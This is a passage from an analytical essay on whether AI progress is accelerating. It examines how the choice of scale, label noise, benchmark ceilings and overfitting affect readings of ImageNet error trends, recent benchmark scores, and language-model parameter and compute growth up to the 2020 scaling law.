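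Their own experiments show where the formula fails. They gave language models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to look up one word after another and keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without written-out reasoning, got fewer than half of the totals right. Its accuracy per step had not stayed constant. Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns and found that past mistakes made new ones more likely, except in models that reasoned at length before answering.

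The assumption of independent steps is safer for ImageNet, where a program judges each photograph separately. But it's hard to think of anyone who needs an unbroken run of correctly labelled photographs, with five guesses allowed for each. So the reciprocal is well justified for long chains of work, but rather weakly justified for the contest these numbers come from.

### Fixing the scale before seeing the answer

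A sceptic may object that the question is worthless because anyone can get the conclusion they want by choosing the scale. The sceptic is right that this can be done. On the scale 1/*e*^(1/6), one divided by the sixth root of the error, the ImageNet winners of 2011, 2014 and 2017 score 1.253, 1.569 and 1.882. The gains are 0.316 and 0.313, so progress on this scale was almost perfectly steady. The sixth root's only merit is that it makes the two gains nearly equal.

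That is also why the trick is easy to guard against. An analyst can choose the scale before computing any rates, justify it without mentioning the result, and then report what the other reasonable scales show. Nobody would have proposed the sixth root under those conditions. For ImageNet, the best-supported choice is probably the log, because the experiments with training data support it and a steady fall on the log scale never leads to an impossible error rate. An honest analyst would then report that progress slowed mildly after 2014, that the slowing is much sharper with the split at 2015, and that the reciprocal shows a speed-up with either split.

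Researchers have had a similar dispute over whether language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) scored the same arithmetic answers from GPT-3 family models in two ways. When they counted only completely correct answers, the larger models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly. When they counted how much of each answer was wrong, the improvement was smooth. The reason is the same multiplication as in the formula for *H*. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of getting a five-digit answer completely right rises from 3% to 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that a real effect should appear on all reasonable measures, and found that at most 5 of the 39 measures in a large collection of language tests showed sudden gains.

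Some effects persist when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports rescoring two multiple-choice tests by the probability that models gave to the right answer. Performance still began to improve at the same point in training, when the models' prediction error fell below a certain level. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a claim of sudden ability as stronger if the effect persists under a different measure.

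When error is below 50% and falling, checking only the first and last scales in the first table can be enough. The table runs from raw error through log-odds and log to the reciprocal, and each scale gives relatively more weight than the one before it to improvements made when the error is already low. If progress speeds up in raw percentage points, it must therefore also speed up on the other three scales, and if it slows on the reciprocal, it must slow on all four. In any other case, the answer depends on the choice of scale.

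The ImageNet series contains one clear case of acceleration and one of slowdown. The winning error fell by 2.4 points in 2011 and by 9.4 in 2012, so progress sped up on every scale, although the 2012 figure is a single step and may be just a jump. The reciprocal of the error rose by 9.7 a year between 2013 and 2015 and by 8.2 a year between 2015 and 2017, so progress slowed on every scale. In percentage points, the fall went from 4.1 a year to 0.7. The slowdown does depend on the choice of years, however, and it is easy to pick 2013 and 2015 after seeing the results.

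## Checking whether the benchmark is near its ceiling

The people who make answer keys make mistakes, so on most benchmarks the best possible error rate is above zero, not zero as the calculations so far have assumed. If a photograph of a school bus is labelled as a passenger car, a program that correctly recognises the bus loses the point. Wrong or ambiguous answers in the key are called label noise. They matter more as programs improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

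### How a floor bends the trend

Suppose the key is wrong for a share *f* of the photographs, and a program misses a share *t* of the rest. Its measured error is

*m* = *f* + (1 − *f*)*t*.

Even a perfect program, with *t* = 0, has a measured error of *f*, so *f* is a floor. Solving for the true error gives *t* = (*m* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). The divisor is the same every year, so it cancels out of any ratio between two years. On the log scale, where only ratios matter, we can correct for the floor by subtracting *f* from each measured error.

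A floor on measured error can make steady progress look like a slowdown. If a program's true error halves every year, from 16% to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, a floor of 1% makes the measured error roughly 17%, 9%, 5%, 3% and 2%. The measured yearly reduction then shrinks from 47% to 33% instead of staying at 50%.

The next table subtracts some invented floors from the winning ImageNet errors of 2011, 2014 and 2017, using the less rounded 6.66% for 2014.

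| Assumed floor | Error left in 2011, 2014 and 2017 | Yearly fall in log error, 2011–2014 | Yearly fall in log error, 2014–2017 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8%, 6.66%, 2.25% | 0.45 | 0.36 | Slowing |
| 0.5% | 25.3%, 6.16%, 1.75% | 0.47 | 0.42 | Mild slowing |
| 1% | 24.8%, 5.66%, 1.25% | 0.49 | 0.50 | Steady |
| 1.5% | 24.3%, 5.16%, 0.75% | 0.52 | 0.64 | Speeding up |
| 2% | 23.8%, 4.66%, 0.25% | 0.54 | 0.98 | Speeding up sharply |

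The floor barely affects the first period, because one point is small compared with 25.8%, but it has a large effect on the second. Half a percentage point, or one photograph in 200, is enough to change the result from steady progress to acceleration.

Some of the earlier findings depend less on the floor. Subtracting the same amount from every year's error rate doesn't change the gains in percentage points, so the slowdown on that scale remains whatever the floor is. The sharper log-scale slowdown after 2015 also remains with a floor of 1.5%, which gives 0.62 a year before 2015 and 0.51 after. It disappears only if the floor is about 1.75% or higher.

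### Human error and a rough estimate of the floor

The 5.1% error often treated as "human level" on ImageNet comes from one person, tested by the competition's organisers. They practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test, at about one a minute, with a list of the 1,000 categories and 13 example pictures of each. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, missed 6.8% of the same photographs. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100, missed 12.0% of 258. Human performance on this test evidently depends a great deal on practice.

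In 2015 a team at Microsoft reported an error of 4.94%, which it believed to be the first published result below the human figure. The annotator labelled only 1,500 photographs, so sampling error puts the true human rate anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%, and a gap of 0.16 points is weak evidence that the program did better. The team wrote that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general, and that its program still failed on pictures people find easy, especially when recognising the object depends on context. By contrast, more than a third of the annotator's mistakes involved fine distinctions between breeds or species, and about a quarter came from not realising that the right category was on the list.

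By 2017 the winning error was less than half the human figure of 5.1%, so that figure is not the floor. The organisers' inspection of the annotator's mistakes gives a better idea of where the floor might be. Of the 1,500 photographs, they found five with plainly wrong labels. The annotator got another 12 wrong that showed many of the listed objects, usually more than five, with little to indicate which one the answer key named. Together these make up 1.1% of the sample, but with so few cases the true share could easily lie between 0.7% and 1.8%. A floor of 0.7% would imply a slight slowdown after 2014, while 1.8% would imply a clear acceleration, so we cannot tell which happened from the ImageNet errors of 2011, 2014 and 2017 on the log scale.

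### What relabelling the photographs revealed

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces many of the noisy labels to how ImageNet's makers collected them. The makers searched the web for each category's name, then asked paid online workers whether each picture contained that object. The workers never chose between labels and did not know what the other 999 categories were. Tsipras and colleagues showed annotators 10,000 of the photographs, each with a short list of possible labels. More than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from at least two categories. In nearly a third of those, most annotators thought the main object was not the one the official label named.

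This matters less when models get more guesses. With one guess, every model that Tsipras and colleagues tested was about ten points less accurate on photographs with several objects, and the gap almost disappeared when they accepted the name of any object in the picture. Allowing five guesses removes most of these errors, so the lowest achievable top-5 error in the competition should be much lower than the lowest achievable top-1 error. However, top-5 scoring also counts some real mistakes on photographs of a single object as correct.

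In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) rechecked the labels for the whole validation set. Researchers usually test their programs on these 50,000 photographs between competitions, and the answers are public. The team kept the official label wherever a group of varied models all agreed with it. For the other 24,889 photographs, five people judged each candidate label. A photograph could have several valid labels, and a program's single guess counted as correct if it matched any of them. The official labels scored 90.02% by this standard, and the two best models scored slightly more.

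Their results for three well-known networks make it possible to compare an earlier period with a later one.

| Network | Top-1 error, official labels | Top-1 error, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 43.6% | 37.1% |
| ResNet-152 (2015) | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| NoisyStudent (2019) | 11.6% | 9.5% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-152, the error fell by 50% on the official labels and by 59% on the new ones. From ResNet-152 to NoisyStudent, it fell by 47% on the official labels but only 38% on the new ones. Better labels therefore make the later progress look slower, while subtracting an error floor makes it look faster.

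Beyer and colleagues' explanation is that the later networks had learned patterns in how the labels were assigned. Photographs with the official label "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. A program that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the official one about 30% of the time, but NoisyStudent matched it 71% of the time. The floor formula assumes that no program can score points on noisy photographs, which is false for strong programs.

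The new labels are not perfect either. When people reviewed the remaining mistakes, they judged some of the programs' answers to be right and others impossible to decide, so a floor under the new labels may explain part of the later slowdown. Even so, subtracting a floor from a late ImageNet result will probably exaggerate the progress somewhat.

### Did the programs overfit to the test?

A more serious objection is that programs improved only on the particular photographs in the test. For years, researchers had chosen designs by their scores on the same validation photographs, so scores could have risen by luck without any improvement in recognition.

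Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, ran dozens of existing programs on a new set of 10,000 photographs. To match the original set, they searched the same photo-sharing site for pictures from a similar period and gave online workers nearly the same instructions. Every program did worse on the new set. The best one's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% with one guess and from 96% to 90% with five, a loss the researchers compared to about five years of progress.

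The pattern of the losses is more informative than their size. If years of reuse had inflated the scores, the newest programs should have lost the most, since their designers had the longest history of choices to build on. In fact the ranking hardly changed, and the newer programs lost slightly less than the old ones. The results closely followed a straight line,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points,

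so each point gained on the old photographs was worth 1.11 points on the new ones.

This is good evidence against the charge of "mere overfitting", but the slope of 1.11 makes it look a little stronger than it is. The new photographs were harder, so the programs' scores on them were nearer the middle of the range, where the same improvement in skill raises a score by more points. Measuring in log-odds largely corrects for this, and the gain from AlexNet to the best network is then 1.32 on the old photographs and 1.20 on the new. About nine-tenths of the progress carried over, so overfitting could account for only a small part of it. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot exclude a form of overfitting that inflates all scores by the same amount, which would make the level of performance misleading but have little effect on the trend in percentage points.

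The drop seems to have come mainly from the choice of photographs. When Recht and colleagues picked the photographs that the most workers had approved, average accuracy was about 2 points above the original level instead of 12 below it. According to Beyer and colleagues, later work traced the drop to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had matched the new photographs to the old ones. The competition winners' error rates should be even less affected by overfitting, because the answers were hidden and submissions were limited.

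The new test set could not detect whether programs had learned the quirks of the original labelling process, because Recht and colleagues had copied that process, and such learning would have raised scores on both sets. Their result is therefore consistent with that of Beyer and colleagues. Programs had become much better at recognising photographs they had never seen, but some of the most recent gains came from guessing the labels in the answer key.

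### ImageNet today

Later attempts to correct ImageNet's validation labels have produced conflicting results. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that more than one study had checked 57% of the validation photographs, but the studies gave identical labels for only 33% of the whole set. Some categories have no clear meaning. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate categories, and every validation photograph in the "canoe" category shows a kayak. An expert hired by Kisel and colleagues found that only one of the 50 validation photographs labelled "black-footed ferret" showed one. Kisel and colleagues also confirmed that 797 validation photographs appear in the training set under a different label, so a program that remembered its training data perfectly would get them wrong.

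The most thorough revision is by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven annotators, with lessons on the known problem categories and suggestions from AI models, went through all 50,000 validation photographs. They judged about 12% of the official labels to be wrong, found several valid labels for 33.3% of the photographs, and found no valid ImageNet label at all for 3.8%. (*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the categories and leaves out most wildlife, puts the share with no valid label at about 5%.)

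Volkov and colleagues report that, of the 48,114 photographs with at least one valid label, 4,150 have an official label that is not valid. A program that always gave a valid answer could match the official label on at most 91.4% of these photographs. EVA-02, the strongest model they list, is close to that ceiling at 91.33%.

But EVA-02 gets 8.6% of the same photographs wrong by the new labels, so it can only have reached 91.33% by repeating some of the official labels' mistakes. It matched the official label on about 43,940 photographs, but gave a valid answer on only about 42,570 of the photographs whose official label is correct. It must therefore have given the official but wrong answer on at least 1,370 photographs, about a third of those with a wrong label. A further gain on the official labels could now come from better recognition or from better imitation of the errors, and we can't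 tell which from the score alone. Researchers in the field still report top-1 accuracy on those labels more often than any other figure.

### The same problems in 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when it appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. But the two scores come from different versions of the set. The original had 50 problems, and a June 2026 revision left 43, according to Epoch AI's page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

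The correction cannot explain the overall rise. If errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, the ceiling would have been 58%, and the launch score of 5% would correspond to about 9% of the sound problems. The increase would still be very large. But the correction could badly distort the shape of that rise. On the same assumption, a model that could solve 90% of the sound problems would have scored 52% before the revision and 90% after it. A chart that joined the old scores to the new would therefore show a jump in June 2026 even if no model had improved.

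SWE-bench Verified has an error floor much like ImageNet's. Models must fix real bugs in published software, and automatic tests check each fix. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems that models most often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no honest solution could pass those tests, the highest possible honest score would be about 84%.

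The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that has memorized the published fix can pass even an unreasonable test, so here too scores can exceed the apparent ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites SWE-bench Verified as a case in which scores may level off because of the test rather than the models. Epoch AI has since rated the benchmark "Flawed".

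On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions, the uncertainty comes from the test software. A model plays through a program called a harness, which shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and manages what it remembers. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation gave the model two scores on the same day, 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. Both scores are genuine, but only the standard one is comparable with earlier results, and the choice between them changes the apparent trend.

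| Date in 2026 | Best score | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.50% | −5.3 |
| 24 July | 30.16% | −0.8 |
| 3 September, standard harness | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| 3 September, OpenAI's features | 99.9% | 6.9 |

The March score is from the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* and the July score is from its page *Claude Opus 5*. With the standard harness, the best score rose at a nearly steady rate in log-odds, by about 1.1 a month up to July and 1.0 a month afterwards. In percentage points, it rose by about 7 a month and then about 24, which looks like a threefold acceleration. Using the 99.9% score instead raises the log-odds rate for the second period to 5.7 a month. Three dates are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the apparent acceleration comes either from the middle of the scale, where the same gain in log-odds adds more points, or from a change of software.

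### Do shorter benchmark lifetimes prove acceleration?

How quickly a benchmark saturates depends on the test as well as on the speed of progress. So even if new benchmarks saturate sooner than old ones did, as examples such as FrontierMath Tier 4 seem to suggest, AI progress isn't necessarily accelerating.

Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that makes this clear, though they offer it only as an illustration. A program has a skill *s*. The questions have an average difficulty μ, and σ measures how widely they spread around it. The expected score is

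Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given value.

Suppose that skill grows by one unit a year and all the questions are equally hard. As skill goes from two units below the difficulty of the questions to two units above, the yearly scores are 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%, so the yearly gains are 14, 34, 34 and 14 points. Even though skill grew steadily, an observer who saw only the first three scores would report that progress had more than doubled in speed, and one who saw only the last three would report a slowdown.

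The time a benchmark takes to reach 95% under the same steady growth depends on where it starts and how varied its questions are.

| Best score at launch | Questions equally hard (σ = 0) | Questions of very varied difficulty (σ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 years | 10.4 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 5.2 years |

Benchmark lifetimes range from 1.6 to 10.4 years even when the pace of progress is the same. If benchmark makers began to choose narrower sets of questions, or to publish them when models could already answer half, lifetimes would shrink without any acceleration. Benchmark makers do choose the difficulty deliberately, because a test that all models fail completely, or all pass, is of little use for comparing them.

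Defenders of the argument have a decent reply in the recent benchmarks. The best models scored only about 5% on Tier 4 and 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at the start, so these benchmarks were not set just beyond what models could already do. ImageNet started much closer to its ceiling. The first winner, in 2010, had the right label among its five guesses for 72% of the photographs, and the error was still falling seven years later. Faster progress could explain why a benchmark starts further from its ceiling and reaches it sooner, but so could a narrower range of difficulty. ImageNet mixes objects that any child could name with more than a hundred breeds of dog, while Tier 4 consists only of very hard mathematics.

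In a broader survey, Akhtar and colleagues rated 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly saturated. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, the share was 42.9%, compared with 54.5% among those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because these figures describe one moment, they don't establish whether benchmarks are becoming saturated sooner. That would require knowing when each benchmark became saturated and comparing older and newer benchmarks at the same age.

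The count of 29 is also uncertain. Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the gap that chance could produce, but they calculate the effect of chance as if a test had only the square root of its number of questions. If the best model scores 90% on a 10,000-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 88%, their method treats the benchmark as having 100 questions and gives a saturation index of 0.81 out of 1, which counts as high. With all 10,000 questions, the index would be practically zero. The formula also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so it can give a high rating to a test on which the best models are all stuck at 40%. The researchers call that stagnation and accept that it is often hard to tell from saturation.

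Benchmark lifetimes could support a claim of acceleration if the tests had similar starting scores and a similar spread of difficulty. Few tests do, which is one reason researchers have built indices that combine many benchmarks on a single scale.

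## Placing the GPT-2 to GPT-3 jump in the record of model sizes

Parameter counts, the other half of the original claim, are simpler to compare than error rates. They have no ceiling and no answer key that could be wrong. The step from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion took fifteen and a half months. Dividing the elapsed time by the number of doublings gives the doubling time:

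15.5 / log₂(175/1.5) = 15.5 / 6.87 ≈ 2.3 months.

The earlier rate comes from OpenAI's first GPT, now usually called GPT-1, which came out in June 2018 with 117 million parameters. GPT-2 followed about eight months later and was about 13 times larger:

8.1 / log₂(1,500/117) = 8.1 / 3.68 ≈ 2.2 months.

OpenAI's models therefore grew at almost the same rate before GPT-2 as after it. The second step was much bigger than the first, 117-fold compared with 13-fold, because it took nearly twice as long.

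This result depends on using a log scale, which is as sensible for model sizes as it is for computing. In raw counts, the models grew by about 0.17 billion parameters a month up to GPT-2 and about 11 billion a month afterwards, a 65-fold increase in the rate.

The comparison also depends on which date is used for GPT-2. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but did not release the full version until that November. With the November date, the doubling time drops from 4.6 months before GPT-2 to 1.0 month after it, which looks like a dramatic acceleration. The February date is fairer because GPT-3 is also dated by its announcement.

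### The models in between

Other laboratories built larger models between GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists the models that led up to it.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters | Compared with the model above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 0.117 billion | – |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.34 billion | 2.9 times |
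| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 4.4 times |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8 billion | 5.3 times |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | 1.4 times |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 1.5 times |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 10.3 times |

Nvidia's researchers described the first of the three intermediate models in *Megatron-LM* (2019). T5 is slightly harder to compare with the others because it has one network that reads the input and another that writes the output. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), this design takes twice as many parameters as a reading network alone. Leaving T5 out would not affect the comparison with GPT-3, since Turing-NLG was larger than T5.

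GPT-3 was 117 times the size of GPT-2 but only ten times the size of Turing-NLG. Some of that tenfold increase could be expected from the earlier trend. Between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG, the size of the largest model in the list grew about 11-fold in a year, doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace, the largest model would have had about 35 billion parameters three and a half months later, when GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3 was five times that size, so it was still well above the trend.

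Taken alone, the last step in the table implies a doubling time of about one month, which could suggest acceleration. But it is only one step, and it followed a year in which growth was slower than between GPT-1 and GPT-2.

OpenAI also chose the size of the last step. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3 with the same basic method, the smallest with 125 million parameters and the second-largest with 13 billion. If OpenAI had stopped at 13 billion, GPT-3 would have been smaller than Turing-NLG, and its size would probably not be cited as evidence of accelerating progress.

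Tenfold jumps had happened before. In *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) collected the sizes of 238 notable systems and counted about four such jumps among language models, including GPT-3's. Another was Word2Vec, a system that represents each word as a list of numbers. Its largest version had about 10 billion parameters some five years before GPT-2. Villalobos and colleagues excluded it as an outlier when fitting their trends, because it works so differently from most other systems. Excluding it is reasonable but matters a great deal, because with Word2Vec included, GPT-2 was far from a record, and the largest language system grew by only about 1.7 times between Word2Vec and Turing-NLG.

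### Growth before and after 2018

A longer record supports the claim of acceleration better than the GPT models do. In *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (Epoch AI, 2021), Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón compiled the sizes of 139 systems built since 1952. They estimated that sizes in every field they looked at doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until some point between 2016 and 2018. After that, language models doubled in size every three to five months.

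They made those estimates by eye, and elsewhere in the same survey they put the later doubling time at four to eight months. On either estimate, language models began growing a few times faster and kept that pace through several record-setting models by different companies, which meets the definition of acceleration. But the change came before GPT-2, so the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 falls entirely within the fast period and cannot show when or whether growth sped up.

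The survey's data have a bias that may exaggerate the change. Its authors called their dataset "biased and noisy" and explained that they had tended to include large models built to test how big a model can be. They also had far more information about recent systems. (They offered readers $5 for each mistake found or system added.)

Villalobos and colleagues fitted trends to their larger collection a year later and found an even sharper break. Across all fields, model sizes doubled about every 39 months from 1952 to 2018 and about every four months from 2018 to 2022. The 39-month doubling time is longer than the corresponding figure in the 2021 survey, at least partly because the data go back to the 1950s. The measured acceleration is therefore about fivefold or ninefold, depending on when the "before" period begins.

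The later figure is also uncertain. Villalobos and colleagues thought that two groups might describe the years after 2018 better than a single trend: models below 20 billion parameters, whose sizes doubled about every eight months, and models above 70 billion, whose sizes showed no trend. But a group capped at 20 billion parameters excludes the largest increases, so eight months is probably too slow for the field as a whole, and four months may be too fast for the typical model.

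Growth in model size accelerated most in language. Vision models grew at a steadier pace, and the growth of game-playing systems slowed. The 2021 survey found no break in the sizes of vision models in 2011 or 2012, although AlexNet produced the largest fall in the winning ImageNet error in 2012. The two examples in the original claim therefore don't support each other very well. The ImageNet error fell abruptly while model sizes kept to their earlier trend, and the abrupt rise from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was in size, which doesn't measure results.

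### GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero

How much training compute grew with GPT-3 depends on which earlier model it is compared with. By common estimates, OpenAI used about 130 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as it had used for GPT-2. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov instead compared GPT-3 with the most compute-intensive model of 2017, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. He found that GPT-3 had needed only about 1.5 times as much compute, according to the summary of his work in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022).

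Lyzhov was responding to a 2018 OpenAI analysis in which Amodei and Hernandez found that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. If compute had kept doubling at that pace after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, the largest run would have grown roughly 550-fold by the time GPT-3 appeared. Lyzhov concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. Language models grew very quickly in those years even though the largest training runs across AI grew very little.

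Sevilla and colleagues disagreed with him about the stall. They argued that both earlier analyses used too few systems and wrongly fitted them to a single trend. In their data on 123 systems, compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. From late 2015 they saw a separate group of models that used very large amounts of compute. Compute for this group doubled about every ten months, with an uncertainty range of roughly 8 to 17 months.

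That grouping is also open to question. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the expensive models by eye, then chose a numerical threshold to match, and they were not confident in the distinction. Their check of record-setting models alone is more informative. The record doubled about once a year after 2015 if the data include AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, AlphaGo Master, but about as fast as it had between 2010 and 2015 if those two are left out. So the evidence for a stall depends heavily on two Go programs from one laboratory, much as the evidence for a surge depends on GPT-3.

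Lyzhov's comparison still limits what we can conclude from the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3, because much of that growth was language research catching up with a level of spending that DeepMind had already reached on a board game. The timing fits this explanation. Villalobos and colleagues note that earlier studies had found that training compute began growing faster in 2015, about three years before model sizes did. They suggest that the delay may reflect growing interest in language and the rise of large language models, which have many parameters for the compute they use.

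### What happened after GPT-3

If the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had been the start of a lasting trend, the next year would have brought another 40-fold increase:

175 billion × 2^(12/2.26) ≈ 7 trillion parameters by May 2021.

That month the South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, a language model with 204 billion parameters, about 17% more than GPT-3. Microsoft and Nvidia reached 530 billion in October 2021 with Megatron-Turing NLG, and Google reached 540 billion in April 2022 with PaLM. Model size tripled in the 23 months from GPT-3 to PaLM, doubling about every 14 months, compared with every 2.3 months from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

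A few systems passed 7 trillion parameters. The 2021 survey mentions a Facebook recommender system, which chooses what to show each user, with 12 trillion. M6-10T, a language model from later that year, had 10 trillion. But these systems were built very differently from GPT-3, so their parameter counts are not directly comparable to its count.

Villalobos and colleagues found that between 2020 and 2022 researchers published many language models below 20 billion parameters and a fair number above 70 billion, but hardly any in between. In simulations of steady exponential growth with random variation, a gap that wide appeared only about once in 100,000 runs. They favoured two explanations. One is that anyone who wanted to beat GPT-3 mostly had to start near its size. The other is that a model above about 20 billion parameters no longer fits on one group of closely linked chips during training,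 so a developer who does the extra engineering may as well build something much larger. The models above the gap did not get larger over time, even after the researchers removed some early models that skewed the trend.

Some developers then turned to smaller models, having found that extra training data could be a better use of their compute. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters in December 2021, while its Chinchilla, three months later, had 70 billion and took slightly more compute to train. Meta's Llama had 65 billion in February 2023. Chinchilla and Llama had far fewer parameters than GPT-3, but by almost any other measure they were not a step backwards.

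Training compute has since grown much faster than model size. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, 2.3 times as many as GPT-3, but Meta used about 120 times as much compute to train it. Measuring the growth of inputs by parameters alone would miss nearly all of that increase.

### Total and active parameters

Parameter counts have also become harder to compare because some models use only part of their parameters on each token (a word or piece of a word). A dense model like GPT-3 uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Its total parameter count includes all the experts, while its active count includes only the parameters used on a single token.

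Mistral AI, a French company, gives the figures for its Mistral Small 4, which has 128 experts and uses 4 of them per token. It has 119 billion parameters in total and 6 billion active. Four experts in 128 is about 3%, yet 6 billion is 5% of 119 billion, because some parts of the model work on every token. If the experts hold *E* billion parameters and the shared parts *S* billion, then

*S* + *E* = 119 and *S* + *E*/32 = 6,

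which gives about 117 billion for the experts and a little over 2 billion for the shared parts. Nearly all of the model sits idle at any moment.

The compute needed to process a token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, so a developer can multiply the total by adding experts, with little extra computation per token. Google's GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model from December 2021, had about 1.2 trillion parameters, four times as many as Gopher, and took slightly less compute to train. Google had already described a 600-billion-parameter model of this type, GShard, in June 2020, about a month after GPT-3. Brown and colleagues had claimed their tenfold lead only over earlier "non-sparse" models, which excludes mixtures of experts.

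By 2026, most of the largest models with published sizes were mixtures of experts, and whether they are bigger than GPT-3 depends on whether one counts all their parameters or only those active for each token.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Total, relative to GPT-3 | Active, relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 1 | 1 |
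| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 3.9 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | July 2026 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 14 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49–52 billion | 6 | 0.28–0.30 |

The range for Mistral Large 4 comes from two sources. Gerke, in *Large 4*, reported about 49 billion active parameters for the preview version, while Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives 52 billion. The figures for its predecessor are from Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025). At the rate of growth over the ten months between the two releases, the total parameter count would double in about 16 months and the active count in 30 to 40 months. The two counts therefore imply quite different speeds, even within one company's line of similar models.

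The contrast is greater over the whole period since GPT-3. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, which is four doublings in a little over six years, or one about every 18 months. That is the pace the 2021 survey found for the years before the boom in language models. But Kimi K3's active parameter count, the number used per token, is only about three-fifths of GPT-3's.

These comparisons leave out most of the leading models because their developers no longer publish sizes. OpenAI gave no parameter count for GPT-4 in March 2023 and has given none for its flagship models since, including GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic and Google haven't published sizes for recent versions of Claude and Gemini either. The published record now consists mostly of models that anyone can download, and the largest models in use could be well above the sizes in that record or below them. OpenAI's flagship models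 have three known sizes, ending with GPT-3, which give two nearly identical growth rates.

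## Converting added size and compute into performance

GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but that figure doesn't show how much better GPT-3 performed. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3 appeared, researchers mostly at OpenAI published a formula relating a model's size to its performance.

### The 2020 scaling law

The formula predicts test loss, a model's average prediction error on text it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually follows, its loss at that point is −ln *p*. The loss is 0 if that probability was 100% and 2.3 if it was 10%.

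Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2. When neither the amount of text nor the training time held a model back, its loss was close to

*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076,

where *N* is the number of parameters. Researchers call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law. Doubling the parameters leaves 2^(−0.076), or about 95%, of the loss. For the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the share left is

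117^(−0.076) ≈ 0.70.

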